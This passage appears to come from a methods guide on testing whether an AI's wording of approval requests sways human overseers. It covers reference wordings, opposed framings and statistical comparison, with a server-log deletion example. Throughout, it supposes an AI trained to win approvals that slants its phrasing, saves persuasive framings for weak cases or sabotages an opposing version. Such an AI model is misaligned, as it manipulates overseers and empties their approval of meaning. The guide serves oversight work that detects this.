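Suppose the AI's wording adds 16 points to approval. If the references' slants average out to zero, the test finds the full 16-point gap. But if the tester makes the references by paraphrasing the AI's wording, they may share its slant. Someone trying to preserve the meaning of "only 12 months" will probably write "just 12 months" or "no more than 12 months". If the paraphrases keep three quarters of the slant, the gap shrinks to 4 points and the AI's question looks harmless.

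A second copy of the same model can reproduce the original question's slant even if it sees only the notes. If training rewarded the AI for winning approvals, every copy has the same habits of phrasing. The copies' questions would then get answers similar to the original's, and that agreement would look like evidence that the original was fair.

Human writers can also lack independence. If they all work for the team that pays for storage, they may all make the deletion sound overdue. Writers who share a distrust of AI cause the opposite error, because their warnings lower the reference rate and make a neutral question look leading.

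### People, other models and translation software

People are slower and more expensive than software, but they are the least likely to share the AI's writing habits. Hiring more writers is probably a better use of money than hiring the best ones. In Landy and colleagues' study, differences in the teams' skill at designing materials explained almost none of the variation in results. However, all the teams were professional researchers, and careless writers might well do worse. Other scientists who read the materials could predict the results to some extent, even among versions written for the same research question. An experienced reader's hunch that a wording is leading is therefore some evidence, but it doesn't replace the test.

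Models from other developers are cheaper, but they may share a slant with the AI or with one another. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five language models paraphrased sentences about scientific findings, and a sixth judged whether each paraphrase sounded more or less certain than the original. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases changed the certainty. Across this task and another in which the models rewrote the findings as news, three of the five raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The other two raised and lowered it about equally often.

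People also change the certainty of scientific claims, though perhaps less often than models do. The same judge found a change in 23.9% of news versions written by people and in 44.3% to 75.3% of those written by models. The comparison is loose because the journalists had different aims and may have had different information.

Telling the models to preserve certainty made their paraphrases about as likely to increase it as to decrease it. But with that instruction and two others, 40.1% of paraphrases still changed the certainty, compared with 50.6% without those instructions.

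These changes matter because the facts behind an approval question often come with hedges. If the tester notes that the backup team *believes* no other copy exists, a model may write that no other copy exists, which will probably make overseers warier of deleting the logs. Several models could make the same change, so using models from different companies does not guarantee independence. Repeated paraphrasing can increase the certainty further. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it had raised the certainty in 20% of cases after one round and in 40% after five rounds of paraphrasing its own output. Each version should therefore be written from the tester's notes, not from an earlier version.

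A tester can reword a question mechanically by using software to translate it into another language and back, which leaves little chance to pick convenient phrasings. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this with a political questionnaire, translating it through German. However, nine of the 62 English statements came back unchanged, including two of those that had contributed most to the differences under study. The respondents were language models, so the results don't show how people would react to such versions.

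A more serious problem for testing an approval question is that round-trip translation starts from the AI's wording. "Only 12 months" has a direct German equivalent, so the slant would probably remain after translation into German and back. Round-trip translation is more useful for making extra versions of an independent writer's question.

### Why one reference wording is not enough

A stimulus is whatever an experimenter shows to participants, and psychologists call the choice of stimuli for an experiment "stimulus sampling". Wells and Windschitl argue in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) that an experiment with one stimulus of each kind effectively has a sample size of one, no matter how many people take part.

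One of their examples is research on child witnesses. Some studies had found that mock jurors believed children less than adults, others that they believed children more, and others no difference. Most of these studies had used one child and one adult giving the same scripted testimony. Wells and two colleagues instead used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and found that credibility varied far more within each age group than between the groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. Most of the earlier studies had therefore compared two particular people rather than children and adults in general.

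In a wording test, the tester has to sample the reference wordings, because each represents all the fair ways of asking the question, but not the AI's wording, because that is the specific wording being tested. If the AI's wording is just another good-faith version, it still has an even chance of getting more approval than a single reference, and with enough respondents almost any gap will be statistically significant. With four references, its chance of getting the most approval falls to one in five.

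A single reference can also hide a leading question, if it happens to favour the action even more than the AI's wording does. Wells and Windschitl call a significant result in the wrong direction a diametrical error. In one of their examples, two groups of stimuli differ but overlap by about half, so picking one stimulus from each group gives the wrong order 10.7% of the time. When that happens, adding participants makes the wrong result more likely to reach significance.

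Even experts overlook the problem of using only one example of each category. Wells and Windschitl sent psychologists a made-up study in which strangers gave directions to a man more often than to a woman, and asked them to list its flaws. When the study called the two people "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", 8% of faculty members pointed out that it had used only one man and one woman. When it called them Frank and Judy, 63% did. Only 48 faculty members replied in all, but the difference is large. A label such as "the neutral wording" can hide the same flaw, so "writer 2's wording" is a safer name.

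How a tester chooses the wordings matters as well as how many there are. In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis complain that psychologists usually choose stimuli unsystematically and don't record how. Their alternative, Mix-and-Match, is to divide the possible stimuli into kinds, sample from each kind by a repeatable procedure, and report the steps on a standard form. Having the four writers draw lots for the opening fact follows the same idea, because it prevents any one order of facts from dominating the references and another tester could repeat it.

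Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, says that five to ten well-chosen stimuli can be more than enough in many situations. He is referring to experiments that test whether an effect has the cause the researcher claims. A wording test must also measure how widely good-faith wordings vary, and a handful of wordings gives only a rough estimate.

Baribault, Donkin and colleagues (2018), in *Metastudies for robust tests of theory*, prefer to randomise as many incidental features of an experiment as possible. They argue that adding variations helps more than collecting more data on each one. For the server logs, software could put the four facts in any of 24 orders, choose among "delete", "erase" and "remove", and end with either of two closing questions, which makes 144 versions. No single version would then affect the overall result much. But all of them would share any slant in the rest of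 the template, and most would get too few answers for the tester to spot the unusual ones.

### Checking that the versions ask the same thing

Software can catch gross errors. Liu and colleagues used a small language model to turn each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They kept a rewrite only if its similarity to the original was at least 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match, and it passed the model's check that the original answers still made sense. For four questions, fewer than five rewrites passed, so the researchers wrote the rest by hand. They then replaced individual words with synonyms and applied the similarity cutoff again. One version that passed read "Please elect the statement that more nearly reflects your personal views." Such awkward wording would distract an overseer, though it may do little harm in training data.

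These checks would be even weaker for approval questions. "Approve" and "Do not approve" make sense as answers to almost any request, so they would still fit if a rewording asked to do something else. Adding "only" and "just" to a question would probably leave its similarity score above the cutoff.

People therefore have to make the final check. They should not be the overseers who take part in the test, because someone who has compared several versions of the question can guess what is being tested and can no longer answer it as an ordinary overseer would.

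Belem and colleagues set up a check of this kind to see whether people agreed with their model judge. They showed 129 people pairs of texts labelled A and B, in random order and without revealing which was the original, and asked which sounded more certain. The people often disagreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 means everyone agrees and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. One checker's opinion is weak evidence on fine distinctions like this, so a tester needs several checkers for each pair.

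For an approval question, the checkers can look for any fact that appears in one version but not another. They can probably agree on that more easily than on certainty. If one writer claimed that deleting the logs would cut storage *costs* by 30%, a checker should notice that the other versions mention only storage space.

The tester can also give each checker one version, take it away, and ask about the facts. Suppose 90% of those who read writer 1's version know that nobody could restore the logs, but only 60% of those who read the AI's version do. The AI's wording would then be obscuring a fact that it includes.

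The tester must finish the checks before anyone sees the approval rates. Otherwise, the tester could drop whichever versions give unwelcome results. Levy Yeyati and colleagues followed this order when they compared their English questionnaire with its official Spanish translation, flagging ten of the 62 items for changes in meaning before they looked at any responses. Leaving those items out later did not reverse the direction of any of their firmer results.

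Checkers should reject a reference wording if it gets the facts wrong, but not just because it sounds biased. Without the biased-sounding versions, the references would vary less than good-faith wordings do, and the AI's wording would stand out too easily. If the AI's own wording fails the check, it adds or omits a fact, and someone has to correct that before the comparison can isolate the effect of wording.

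### Asking the overseers and comparing their answers

The tester now assigns each overseer to one of the five versions at random and collects one answer from each. Suppose 100 overseers answer each version, with these invented results:

| Version | Approval rate | Rate expected if the four writers' versions were equally persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Writer 1 | 46% | 46% |
| Writer 4 | 50% | 49.5% |
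| Writer 2 | 53% | 52.5% |
| Writer 3 | 55% | 56% |
| AI | 67% | – |

The four references average 51%, so the AI's wording effect is 16 percentage points. The last column allows for chance. If all four references had a true approval rate of 51% and each was shown to 100 people, the lowest observed rate would still be about 46% on average and the highest about 56%. The actual rates are very close to this pattern, so there is no sign that it mattered which writer's wording an overseer saw, although groups of this size could easily hide real differences of a few points.

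Simonsohn recommends showing this comparison in a stimulus plot, which charts the result for each stimulus, sorted by size, next to the spread that chance would produce. He applied it to a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret if that person acted intentionally. Across 20 pairs of stories, the study found a clear average effect, but nearly half the pairs showed none. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to reveal the deliberate cutting in order to help him, which is not what the study meant to measure.

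Comparing individual versions can also help explain the AI's lead. The AI's question and writer 4's both open with the company's policy, but writer 4's got only 50%. The opening is therefore probably not the reason, and phrases such as "just twice" and "tidy them away" are more likely causes.

An average can also hide large differences that cancel out. In another study that Simonsohn reanalysed, participants choosing a partner for a task chose Black partners 23% of the time when the photographs showed expansive poses and 22% when they showed constricted ones. But they chose one of the men 13% of the time in an expansive pose and 47% in a constricted one. Similarly, if two reference wordings got 30% approval and two got 80%, they would average 55%, and an AI's wording that also got 55% would look ordinary. Yet approval would depend heavily on who had written the question, and a yes to any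 one version would be weak evidence that overseers want the logs deleted.

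## How does a test with opposed framings work?

All five versions of the server-log question asked overseers to agree to a deletion. If some people agree to almost any request, all five approval rates are too high by about the same amount, so comparing them will not reveal the error. A test with opposed framings can reveal it, because it also measures how people answer when the question is written to favour the other answer.

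The tester randomly splits overseers into two groups and gives each group a different version of the question. Both versions state the same facts, but one favours yes and the other favours no. The version that favours yes may be the AI's own. Because the split is random, each group's answers show roughly how the other group would have answered the same version, though nobody can know how a particular overseer would have answered the version they did not see.

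### Ways to reverse a question

The tester can reverse one feature of the question at a time. Both versions in each row below would also include the four facts about the logs.

| Feature | Version that favours deletion | Version that favours keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | Should the AI delete the server logs older than 14 months? | Should the AI keep the server logs older than 14 months? |
| Default | I will delete the logs older than 14 months on Friday unless you tell me to stop. | I will keep the logs older than 14 months unless you tell me by Friday to delete them. |
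| Gain or loss | May I delete the older logs? We would keep every log from the past 14 months. | May I delete the older logs? We would lose every log from before the past 14 months. |

Reversing the polarity changes which outcome a "yes" brings about, so it can detect yes-saying, the tendency to say yes whatever the question. Suppose 60% of one group say yes to deleting the logs and 55% of the other say yes to keeping them. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people would say yes to both.

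The verbs can also matter, and can work in the opposite direction to yes-saying. In Rugg's experiment on speeches against democracy, 62% of people would not allow them but only 46% would forbid them, so at least 16% would have refused to allow the speeches without agreeing to forbid them. To separate the effect of the verbs from yes-saying, the tester can replace "yes" and "no" with buttons marked "Delete the logs" and "Keep the logs". The gap came from yes-saying if it disappears with these buttons, and more likely from the verbs if it remains.

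Reversing the default changes what happens when the overseer does nothing. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) gives a hypothetical example in which 40% of an internet company's customers let it use their data if they have to opt in, and 65% do if they have to opt out. A test of defaults must let people ignore the question, as they can at work, and count silence as accepting the default. A survey that makes everyone click a button would miss most of the effect.

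In the gain-or-loss pair, a yes means deletion in both versions, so a tendency to say yes cannot explain a difference in the answers. The versions differ in whether they draw attention to the logs the company keeps or to those it loses. Some pairs that mention gains and losses are not opposed. For example, "Deleting the logs would free 30% of our storage" and "Keeping the logs would cost us 30% of our storage" both argue for deletion. *Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry by the psychologists Sher and McKenzie, reports that people are usually more willing to act when they hear about the disadvantages of not acting, so the second sentence may well be more persuasive.

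The tester can also reverse everything at once by giving a language model the facts and telling it to write a question that will get a no. It might write:

> Should we let the AI permanently erase every server log older than 14 months? No other copy exists, so nobody could ever restore them. Engineers still opened logs of this age twice in the past year. The logs take up only 30% of our storage. Company policy requires us to keep logs for 12 months.

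This test doesn't isolate any one feature of the wording, but it comes closest to answering the counterfactual question because a capable writer with the opposite aim chose every word of the opposing version. The checkers should still compare that version with the facts, since a model trying to win may invent some.

The AI under test, or another copy of it, should not write the opposing version. If its training rewarded approvals, it might make a weak case for refusal, and the approval would then seem to depend less on wording than it does. A much better writer than the AI would make almost any approval seem to depend on wording. One way to avoid both problems is to have a different model write a version for each side and compare the AI's wording with both.

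### What two approval rates reveal

Suppose 70% of overseers approve under the favourable version and 40% under the unfavourable one. It is tempting to conclude that 30% of people follow the framing, but that requires an assumption. There are four types of overseer, depending on how each would answer the two versions:

| | Would approve under the unfavourable version | Would refuse under the unfavourable version |
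|---|---|---|
| **Would approve under the favourable version** | Always approves ($a$) | Follows the framing ($f$) |
| **Would refuse under the favourable version** | Reacts against the framing ($d$) | Always refuses ($r$) |

People who always approve and those who follow the framing approve when they see the favourable version, so $a+f=0.70$. People who always approve and those who react against the framing approve when they see the unfavourable version, so $a+d=0.40$. All four shares add up to 1, which gives three equations with four unknowns, too few to determine the shares.

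Goldin and Reck solve this by assuming that nobody reacts against the framing, an assumption they call frame monotonicity. With $d=0$, 40% of people approve either way, 30% follow the framing, and the remaining 30% refuse either way. Let $Y_1$ be the approval rate under the favourable version and $Y_0$ the rate under the unfavourable one. Among consistent answerers, the people who give the same answer to both versions, the share who approve is

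$$\frac{a}{a+r}=\frac{Y_0}{Y_0+(1-Y_1)}=\frac{0.40}{0.40+0.30}\approx 57\%$$

The formula works because only consistent people answer against a framing. Anyone who approves despite the unfavourable wording, or refuses despite the favourable wording, would have given the same answer to the other version. The tester can therefore measure the consistent group without knowing exactly who belongs to it. With 100 overseers per version, the method in Goldin and Reck's online appendix gives the 57% a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

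Averaging the two approval rates, which gives 55% here, counts half of those who follow the framing as approving and half as refusing, and this pulls the result towards 50%. That can change the outcome if the company requires a two-thirds majority. With approval rates of 80% and 50%, the average is 65%, which falls short, while approval among consistent answerers is 71%, which is enough.

The formula depends on three other assumptions. Each person must see a randomly chosen version. The framing must not change which outcome people want. And people who would give the same answer under either framing must be choosing what they want, which isn't always true. An overseer who doesn't know that auditors will ask for the old logs might approve the deletion under any wording and regret it later. The test would miss this mistake because it detects only mistakes that the framing causes.

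### From consistent answerers to everyone

The 57% leaves out the people who follow the framing. If none of them want the logs deleted, 40% of all overseers do, and if all of them do, 70% do. Without more assumptions or data, the true share could be anywhere in between. Research on non-attitudes suggests that some people who follow the framing may have no preference at all. In that case, the 57% is the most the tester can learn about what overseers prefer.

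If people who follow the framing do have preferences, 57% is the right figure for everyone only if how easily people are led is unrelated to what they want. Goldin and Reck think the two are often related. Education or experience may affect both, and people may try harder to resist a framing when they have more to lose from the wrong answer. Suppose the engineers who need the old logs care a lot, while the staff who want the storage back hardly care. The engineers will refuse under any wording and the others will mostly follow the framing, so 57% will be lower than the share of people who want the deletion. When they applied their method to enrolment in an employer's pension plan, Goldin and Reck found a strong relationship between employees' sensitivity to the default and their preference for joining.

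One remedy is to analyse similar people separately. Suppose half the overseers are engineers and half are managers, with these invented results:

| Group | Favourable version | Unfavourable version | Consistent people | Approval among consistent people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 50% | 40% | 90% | 44% |
| Managers | 90% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone | 70% | 40% | 70% | 57% |

Managers make up half of all overseers but only 36% of the consistent ones, because the framing sways more of them than of the other overseers. Giving managers and other overseers equal weight raises the estimate from 57% to 62%. This assumes that, within each group, people who follow the framing want the same things as those who don't.

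Another remedy is to make some people easier to lead without changing what they want, for example by hurrying them or having them memorise a ten-digit number. Suppose the two framings get approval rates of 70% and 40% when people have plenty of time, but 75% and 35% when they are hurried. With more time, the share who approve under both framings rises from 35% to 40%, and the share who refuse under both rises from 25% to 30%. So 10% of people can resist the framing only when they aren't hurried, and half of them want the logs deleted. The result describes only that 10%, but they probably resemble the people who follow the framing more than the rest of the consistent group does.

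### When people react against a framing

If some people do the opposite of what a framing encourages, the formula gives the wrong answer. With approval rates of 70% and 40%, as many as 30% of people could be reacting against the framing. In that extreme case, 10% would approve either way, 60% would follow the framing and nobody would refuse either way, so approval among consistent people would be 100%. The calculated 57% is therefore only a minimum. The bounds on approval among everyone also widen from 40–70% to 10–100%, which makes them almost useless to the tester.

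The error always pulls the calculated share towards 50%, because the formula counts half the people who react against the framing as consistent approvers and half as consistent refusers. Goldin and Reck also point out that a majority could choose one option under each framing even though most people prefer the other. Suppose 60% approve under each version, so the wording seems to have no effect. Even so, 20% might approve either way, while 40% follow the framing and 40% react against it. If everyone whose answer changes would prefer to keep the logs, 80% oppose the deletion even though a majority approves it under both versions.

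Random answers have a similar effect. If 20% of overseers pick an answer by tossing a coin, they add 10 percentage points to approval under each version, and the formula treats them as 10% who always approve and 10% who always refuse. Without them, the 57% would be 60%. Some of them would also answer against both framings by chance, without reacting against either.

*How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows when people might resist a framing. Nearly 600 Americans read a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. In one version, girls did "just as well as" boys, which subtly makes boys the standard, and the other version swapped the two. Readers then had to say which sex was naturally better at maths. Among those who did not mention the comparison when asked what had influenced them, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% when girls were.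 The gap was smaller among those who did mention it, at 51% and 29%.

So people who recognised the wording's influence were less affected by it, but still moved in the direction it suggested on average. In some of the earlier experiments that Holmes and colleagues describe, such people moved in the opposite direction. In a further experiment comparing groups with no stereotype about maths, such as people from Montana and Wyoming, recognising the influence did not reduce the effect. People seem to push back when they have a reason to reject what the wording implies. An overseer who already suspects the AI of wanting the logs gone has such a reason, and may refuse *because* the AI wrote "tidy them away".

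### The choice of framing as evidence

The main objection to this kind of test is that people may have good reason to answer two framings differently. Sher and McKenzie argue that logically equivalent descriptions (each must be true whenever the other is) can still convey different information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. In their example, someone can report a research team's record as successes or as failures. People are more likely to mention the successes if the team is generally impressive, so hearing about successes gives a listener evidence that the team is impressive.

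Listeners do draw such conclusions. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people valued a basketball player more highly when they read that he "made 40% of shots" than when they read that he "missed 60% of shots". A second group estimated how a typical player performs, and they guessed lower when they read "made". A third group saw both of the player's figures along with one of those estimates. Their valuations differed in much the same way, with the lower estimates leading people to value him more highly. Another experiment found a much smaller framing effect among people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew what was typical.

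When the AI writes that engineers opened the logs "just twice", an overseer may infer that twice is unusually few. A default can also suggest what the person who set it recommends. If overseers draw such inferences, the 30% who seem to follow the framing may have changed their minds in response to evidence. The framing would then have changed which outcome they want, given what they believe, but Goldin and Reck assume that it doesn't.

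One reply is that an AI's choice of framing should carry no weight unless the overseer trusts the AI. Bayes's rule makes the condition more exact. If $F$ means that the AI used the favourable framing, then

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid F)}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid F)}=\frac{P(F\mid\text{safe})}{P(F\mid\text{unsafe})}\times\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}$$

Suppose an AI uses the favourable framing for 90% of safe deletions and 30% of unsafe ones. An overseer who initially thought a deletion was equally likely to be safe or unsafe should, after seeing that framing, think it 75% likely to be safe. But an AI trained to win approvals may use the favourable framing every time, and then the overseer should stay at 50%. If the AI saves its most persuasive wording for its weakest cases, the overseer should go below 50% on seeing that wording.

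The reply is therefore mostly right, but trusting the AI to tell the truth is not enough. An AI that never states a falsehood can still describe every deletion as favourably as possible, so the overseer also needs to know whether its framing depends on the merits of the case.

Even a framing that carries information creates a problem for oversight. The company asks for a person's approval as a check on the AI's judgement. If the overseer says yes because the wording conveys that the AI thinks the deletion is fine, the approval mostly repeats the AI's opinion. It would be better for the AI to write "I recommend deleting these logs" and give its reasons, so the overseer can question them.

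To find out how much of a gap comes from inferences like these, the tester can tell everyone that a coin toss decided the wording, which makes the choice of framing uninformative. Both versions can also state the AI's recommendation and how often engineers open newer logs, so that people don't have to infer either from the wording. If the gap closes, people were probably using the framing as evidence. If it stays open, either something else about the wording affects them or they can't set the inference aside. The experiments on framing as evidence mostly use imagined human speakers, so they don't show how much people infer from an AI's choice of words.

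McKenzie and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on information. A person may value a hat at somewhere between \$10 and \$20 without having an exact price in mind. If one framing leads them to buy it for \$15 and another leads them to decline, neither choice is a mistake. This is a good defence of the person, but it doesn't help an AI that needs approval. An overseer with no preference between keeping and deleting the logs can reasonably say yes to deleting them, but that doesn't show that they wanted the logs deleted.

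### Showing people both framings

Many people don't correct framing effects when they see the two versions together, as we would expect if the effects were mistakes. In an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, 45% of people rated the same ground beef differently when it was described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat". The researchers then showed participants the descriptions side by side, explained that they differed only in framing, and let them change their ratings. Only 15% of participants did, mostly to make their ratings match, so at least 30% left them different. Reading arguments for and against consistency led just 2% to make further changes.

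They also tried the disease problem, in which people choose between saving some lives for certain and gambling on saving everyone. Each person answered both framings in turn, and 71% chose the certain option when the question described lives saved, compared with 55% when it described deaths. That 16-point gap is much smaller than the 50-point gap in Tversky and Kahneman's original study, but that may not be because people saw both framings. The researchers had also altered the problem slightly and reported results only for the 53% of participants who passed a difficult comprehension question.

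These figures also give rare direct evidence of whether people react against a framing. About 20% of participants showed a framing effect in their own two answers. Given the 16-point gap, roughly 2% to 4% switched in the direction opposite to the usual one, depending on whether the 20% includes them. For this problem at least, the assumption that nobody reacts against the framing is approximately correct.

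Putting both framings into a single statement may work better. Gigerenzer (2014), in *Should patients listen to how doctors frame messages?*, points out that doctors who want to stay neutral can say that 90% of patients are alive five years after surgery and that 10% are dead. He says framing effects tend to disappear when people get the full information. McKenzie and colleagues cite a version of the disease problem in which the effect vanished when the certain option mentioned both the 200 people saved and the 400 not saved.

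However, the effect of a combined statement isn't necessarily halfway between those of the two framings. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw only survival rates, or both survival and death rates, were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only death rates. Similarly, in a trial in the review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, people who read only the negative framing found the more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable than people who read the positive framing or a mixture. The mixture may have removed the negative framing's slant, or it may have kept some of the positive framing's slant. A tester therefore can't assume that a question containing both framings is neutral.

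Asking overseers to think harder is a weaker remedy than showing them the opposing version, which at least gives them something new to think about. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) found in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* that framing effects were just as common when people had to justify their choices, and among people who enjoy thinking.

Showing people both versions spoils the original comparison, though, because once someone has read the case against deletion, their answer no longer shows the effect of the AI's wording alone. Goldin and Reck add that the order of the two framings may affect people's choices. The tester should therefore show each person one randomly chosen version and record their answer before showing them the other. The first answers give the approval rates for the formula, and the second answers show how many people switch in each direction.

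## How are the answers to different wordings compared?

The tester first measures how much the answers to two wordings differ, then works out how often the answers to two good-faith wordings would differ that much. The second step is harder.

### Measures of difference

For yes-or-no answers, the usual measure is the difference in approval share. If 74% of people approve under the AI's wording and 62% under a reference wording, the difference is 12 percentage points.

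When there are more than two options, the approval share can miss most of the change. Suppose the server-log question has three buttons and gets these invented results:

| Answer | AI's wording | Reference wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 57% | 52% | +5 points |
| Do not approve | 29% | 21% | +8 points |
| I need more information | 14% | 27% | −13 points |

Approval rises by only 5 points, but about half of the people who would have asked for more information no longer do. The total variation distance captures the whole change. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of people who choose option $k$ under the two wordings, it is

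$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac12\sum_k|p_k-q_k|=\frac12(5+8+13)=13\text{ points}$$

The total variation distance between two wordings is the smallest share of people who would have to change their answers for the results of one wording to match those of the other. With only two options, it equals the absolute difference in approval share.

The total variation distance can't be negative, so chance pushes it above zero. If two groups of 100 people answered the same question, and the true shares were those in the reference column, the distance between the groups would still average about 8 points. The tester should therefore compare the AI's distance from the references with the references' distances from one another, not with zero.

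For ratings, the simplest measure is the difference in means. If people rate the deletion from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable), and the averages are 3.6 for the AI's wording and 3.2 for the reference, the difference is 0.4. The means can match even when a wording moves people from the middle of the scale to both ends. The total variation distance would detect that, but neither measure can detect people who swap ratings with each other.

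### A model of one answer

A simple model of yes-or-no answers has three parts:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=a_i+w_j+e_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the chance that person $i$ approves after reading wording $j$. The left-hand side is the log-odds of approval, which is zero when approval and refusal are equally likely. On the right, $a_i$ is the person's leaning, $w_j$ is the effect of the wording, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The noise includes any reaction particular to that person and that wording, such as a dislike of the word "erase".

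Log-odds keep the chance of approval between 0 and 1, and they account for wording having less room to raise approval when it is already high. An approval rate of 62% corresponds to log-odds of 0.49, and 74% to 1.05. If everyone were equally inclined to approve, a wording that raised the log-odds by that difference of 0.56 would lift approval by 12 points from 62%, but by only 2 points from 95%.

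Since each overseer sees one wording, the tester can't separate a person's leaning from the noise, but random assignment makes this unnecessary.

The reference wordings stand for all the fair ways of asking the question, so the model treats their $w_j$ as a sample. Treating them as fixed would limit the conclusion to those particular wordings. Statisticians call a sampled effect a random effect, which is slightly misleading because it suggests a random draw. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that the researcher need not have chosen the stimuli (here, the wordings) at random, as long as they could have chosen others.

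### One AI wording and twenty references

Suppose a tester collects 20 reference wordings and shows each of them, and the AI's wording, to 200 people. The reference wordings average 62% approval, and the AI's wording gets 74%. After removing sampling noise, the standard deviation of approval across good-faith wordings (the wording spread) is 4 percentage points.

The tester has to calculate the spread due to wording, because chance makes the observed approval rates vary more than the true ones. With 200 people per wording and approval around 62%, chance alone would give the reference wordings a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.62\times0.38/200}$, or 3.4 points. If their observed standard deviation is 5.3 points, subtracting the variance due to chance leaves a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5.3^2-3.4^2}\approx4$ points due to wording.

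A standard comparison of two proportions ignores the spread. It treats the references as one group of 4,000 people and divides the gap by its standard error:

$$z=\frac{0.74-0.62}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.62\times0.38}{200}+\dfrac{0.62\times0.38}{4000}}}\approx\frac{0.120}{0.035}\approx3.4$$

The formula uses 62% for both groups because it starts from the assumption that the AI's wording is no different. A $z$ this far from zero would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. But this calculation assumes that every good-faith wording has the same true approval rate, which a 4-point spread contradicts. Including the spread adds two terms:

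$$z=\frac{0.12}{\sqrt{0.035^2+0.04^2+\dfrac{0.04^2}{20}}}\approx\frac{0.120}{0.054}\approx2.2$$

The term $0.04^2$ allows for the possibility that the AI's wording is an ordinary good-faith version that happens to be more persuasive than most. The last term allows for the twenty reference wordings being an unusual sample. The p-value rises from 0.0007 to about 0.03, or to about 0.04 if we also account for the tester having estimated the spread from only 20 wordings. The result is still significant at the 5% level, but only narrowly.

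Leaving out the $0.04^2$ term would give a $z$ of 3.3, but that would only test whether the AI's wording gets more approval than the *average* good-faith wording, as about half of all good-faith wordings do.

### More people or more wordings

It is natural to respond to a borderline result by recruiting more people. The table shows what that would achieve if the approval rates and the wording spread stayed the same:

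| People per wording | $z$ ignoring the spread | $z$ including the spread | Good-faith wordings wrongly flagged at the 5% level if the test ignores the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 10.8 | 2.8 | 61% |
| 20,000 | 34 | 2.9 | 87% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.9 | 100% |

If the test includes the spread among wordings, $z$ cannot exceed about 2.9 however many people answer, because more answers improve the estimate of how persuasive these 21 wordings are but add no information about other possible wordings. A test that ignores the spread gets worse as more people answer, because even a tiny gap becomes significant.

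Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe the same limit in terms of power, the chance that a test detects a real difference. They show that with a fixed number of stimuli, power usually levels off before it gets close to 100%, sometimes much lower, even though many researchers assume that adding enough participants will get it there. In one of their examples, two sets of stimuli differ by a medium-sized effect, and differences between individual stimuli account for 30% of the variation in responses. According to their formula, power with unlimited participants would be only about 20% with 8 stimuli in total and about 70% with 32.

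Their example has every participant respond to every stimulus, but the limit also applies when each person sees only one, as in a wording test. Adding people per wording raises the power only to a ceiling below 1, while adding wordings can raise it to 1. Experimenters tend to use more participants than stimuli. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants and 12 stimuli.

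Anyone checking a wording test should commission new reference wordings as well as recruit new people, because relying on one set of stimuli can mislead a whole field. Psychologists once studied the "risky shift", an apparent tendency for groups to take bigger risks than individuals. According to *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, almost all of this work used a single set of stimuli, which later proved highly unrepresentative. Repeating the studies with new participants but the same stimuli would not have exposed the problem.

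The spread is also hard to estimate from only a few wordings. In the earlier server-log example, the four writers' versions differed no more than chance would predict, so the best estimate of the wording spread is zero. But the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 14 points, and if the true spread were 14 points, the AI's 16-point lead would be unremarkable. With twenty reference wordings and an estimated spread of 4 points, the interval would be about 2 to 7 points.

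More references can't remove all the uncertainty either, because there is still only one AI wording. With unlimited people and references, a 12-point gap would be three times the 4-point spread, so $z$ would level off at 3.0. Judd and colleagues found that more stimuli bring power to 1, but that result requires more stimuli on both sides of the comparison.

The tester can also make the test more sensitive with the same 4,200 people by showing the AI's wording to more of them. Most of the sampling noise comes from the AI's wording, because only 200 people see it while 4,000 see the references. Showing the AI's wording to 1,000 people and each reference to 160 would raise $z$ from 2.2 to 2.7.

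Simonsohn and his co-authors reject the idea behind these calculations, at least for most psychology experiments. They argue that researchers should choose stimuli to rule out other explanations of an effect, not to resemble the stimuli they didn't choose. This suits research into why an effect occurs, but a wording test has to judge the AI against wordings that nobody chose. Their objection still partly applies, because there is no complete list of good-faith wordings from which a tester could draw a random sample. The wording spread therefore describes what writers like those the tester hired would produce, and writers from another company might vary more.

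### Ranking the wordings

A simpler test uses only the order of the approval rates. With 20 reference wordings, an ordinary good-faith wording has a 1 in 21 chance of having the highest approval rate, so ranking first gives a p-value of 0.048.

More generally, if $b$ of the $w$ reference wordings get at least as much approval as the AI's, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{w+1}$$

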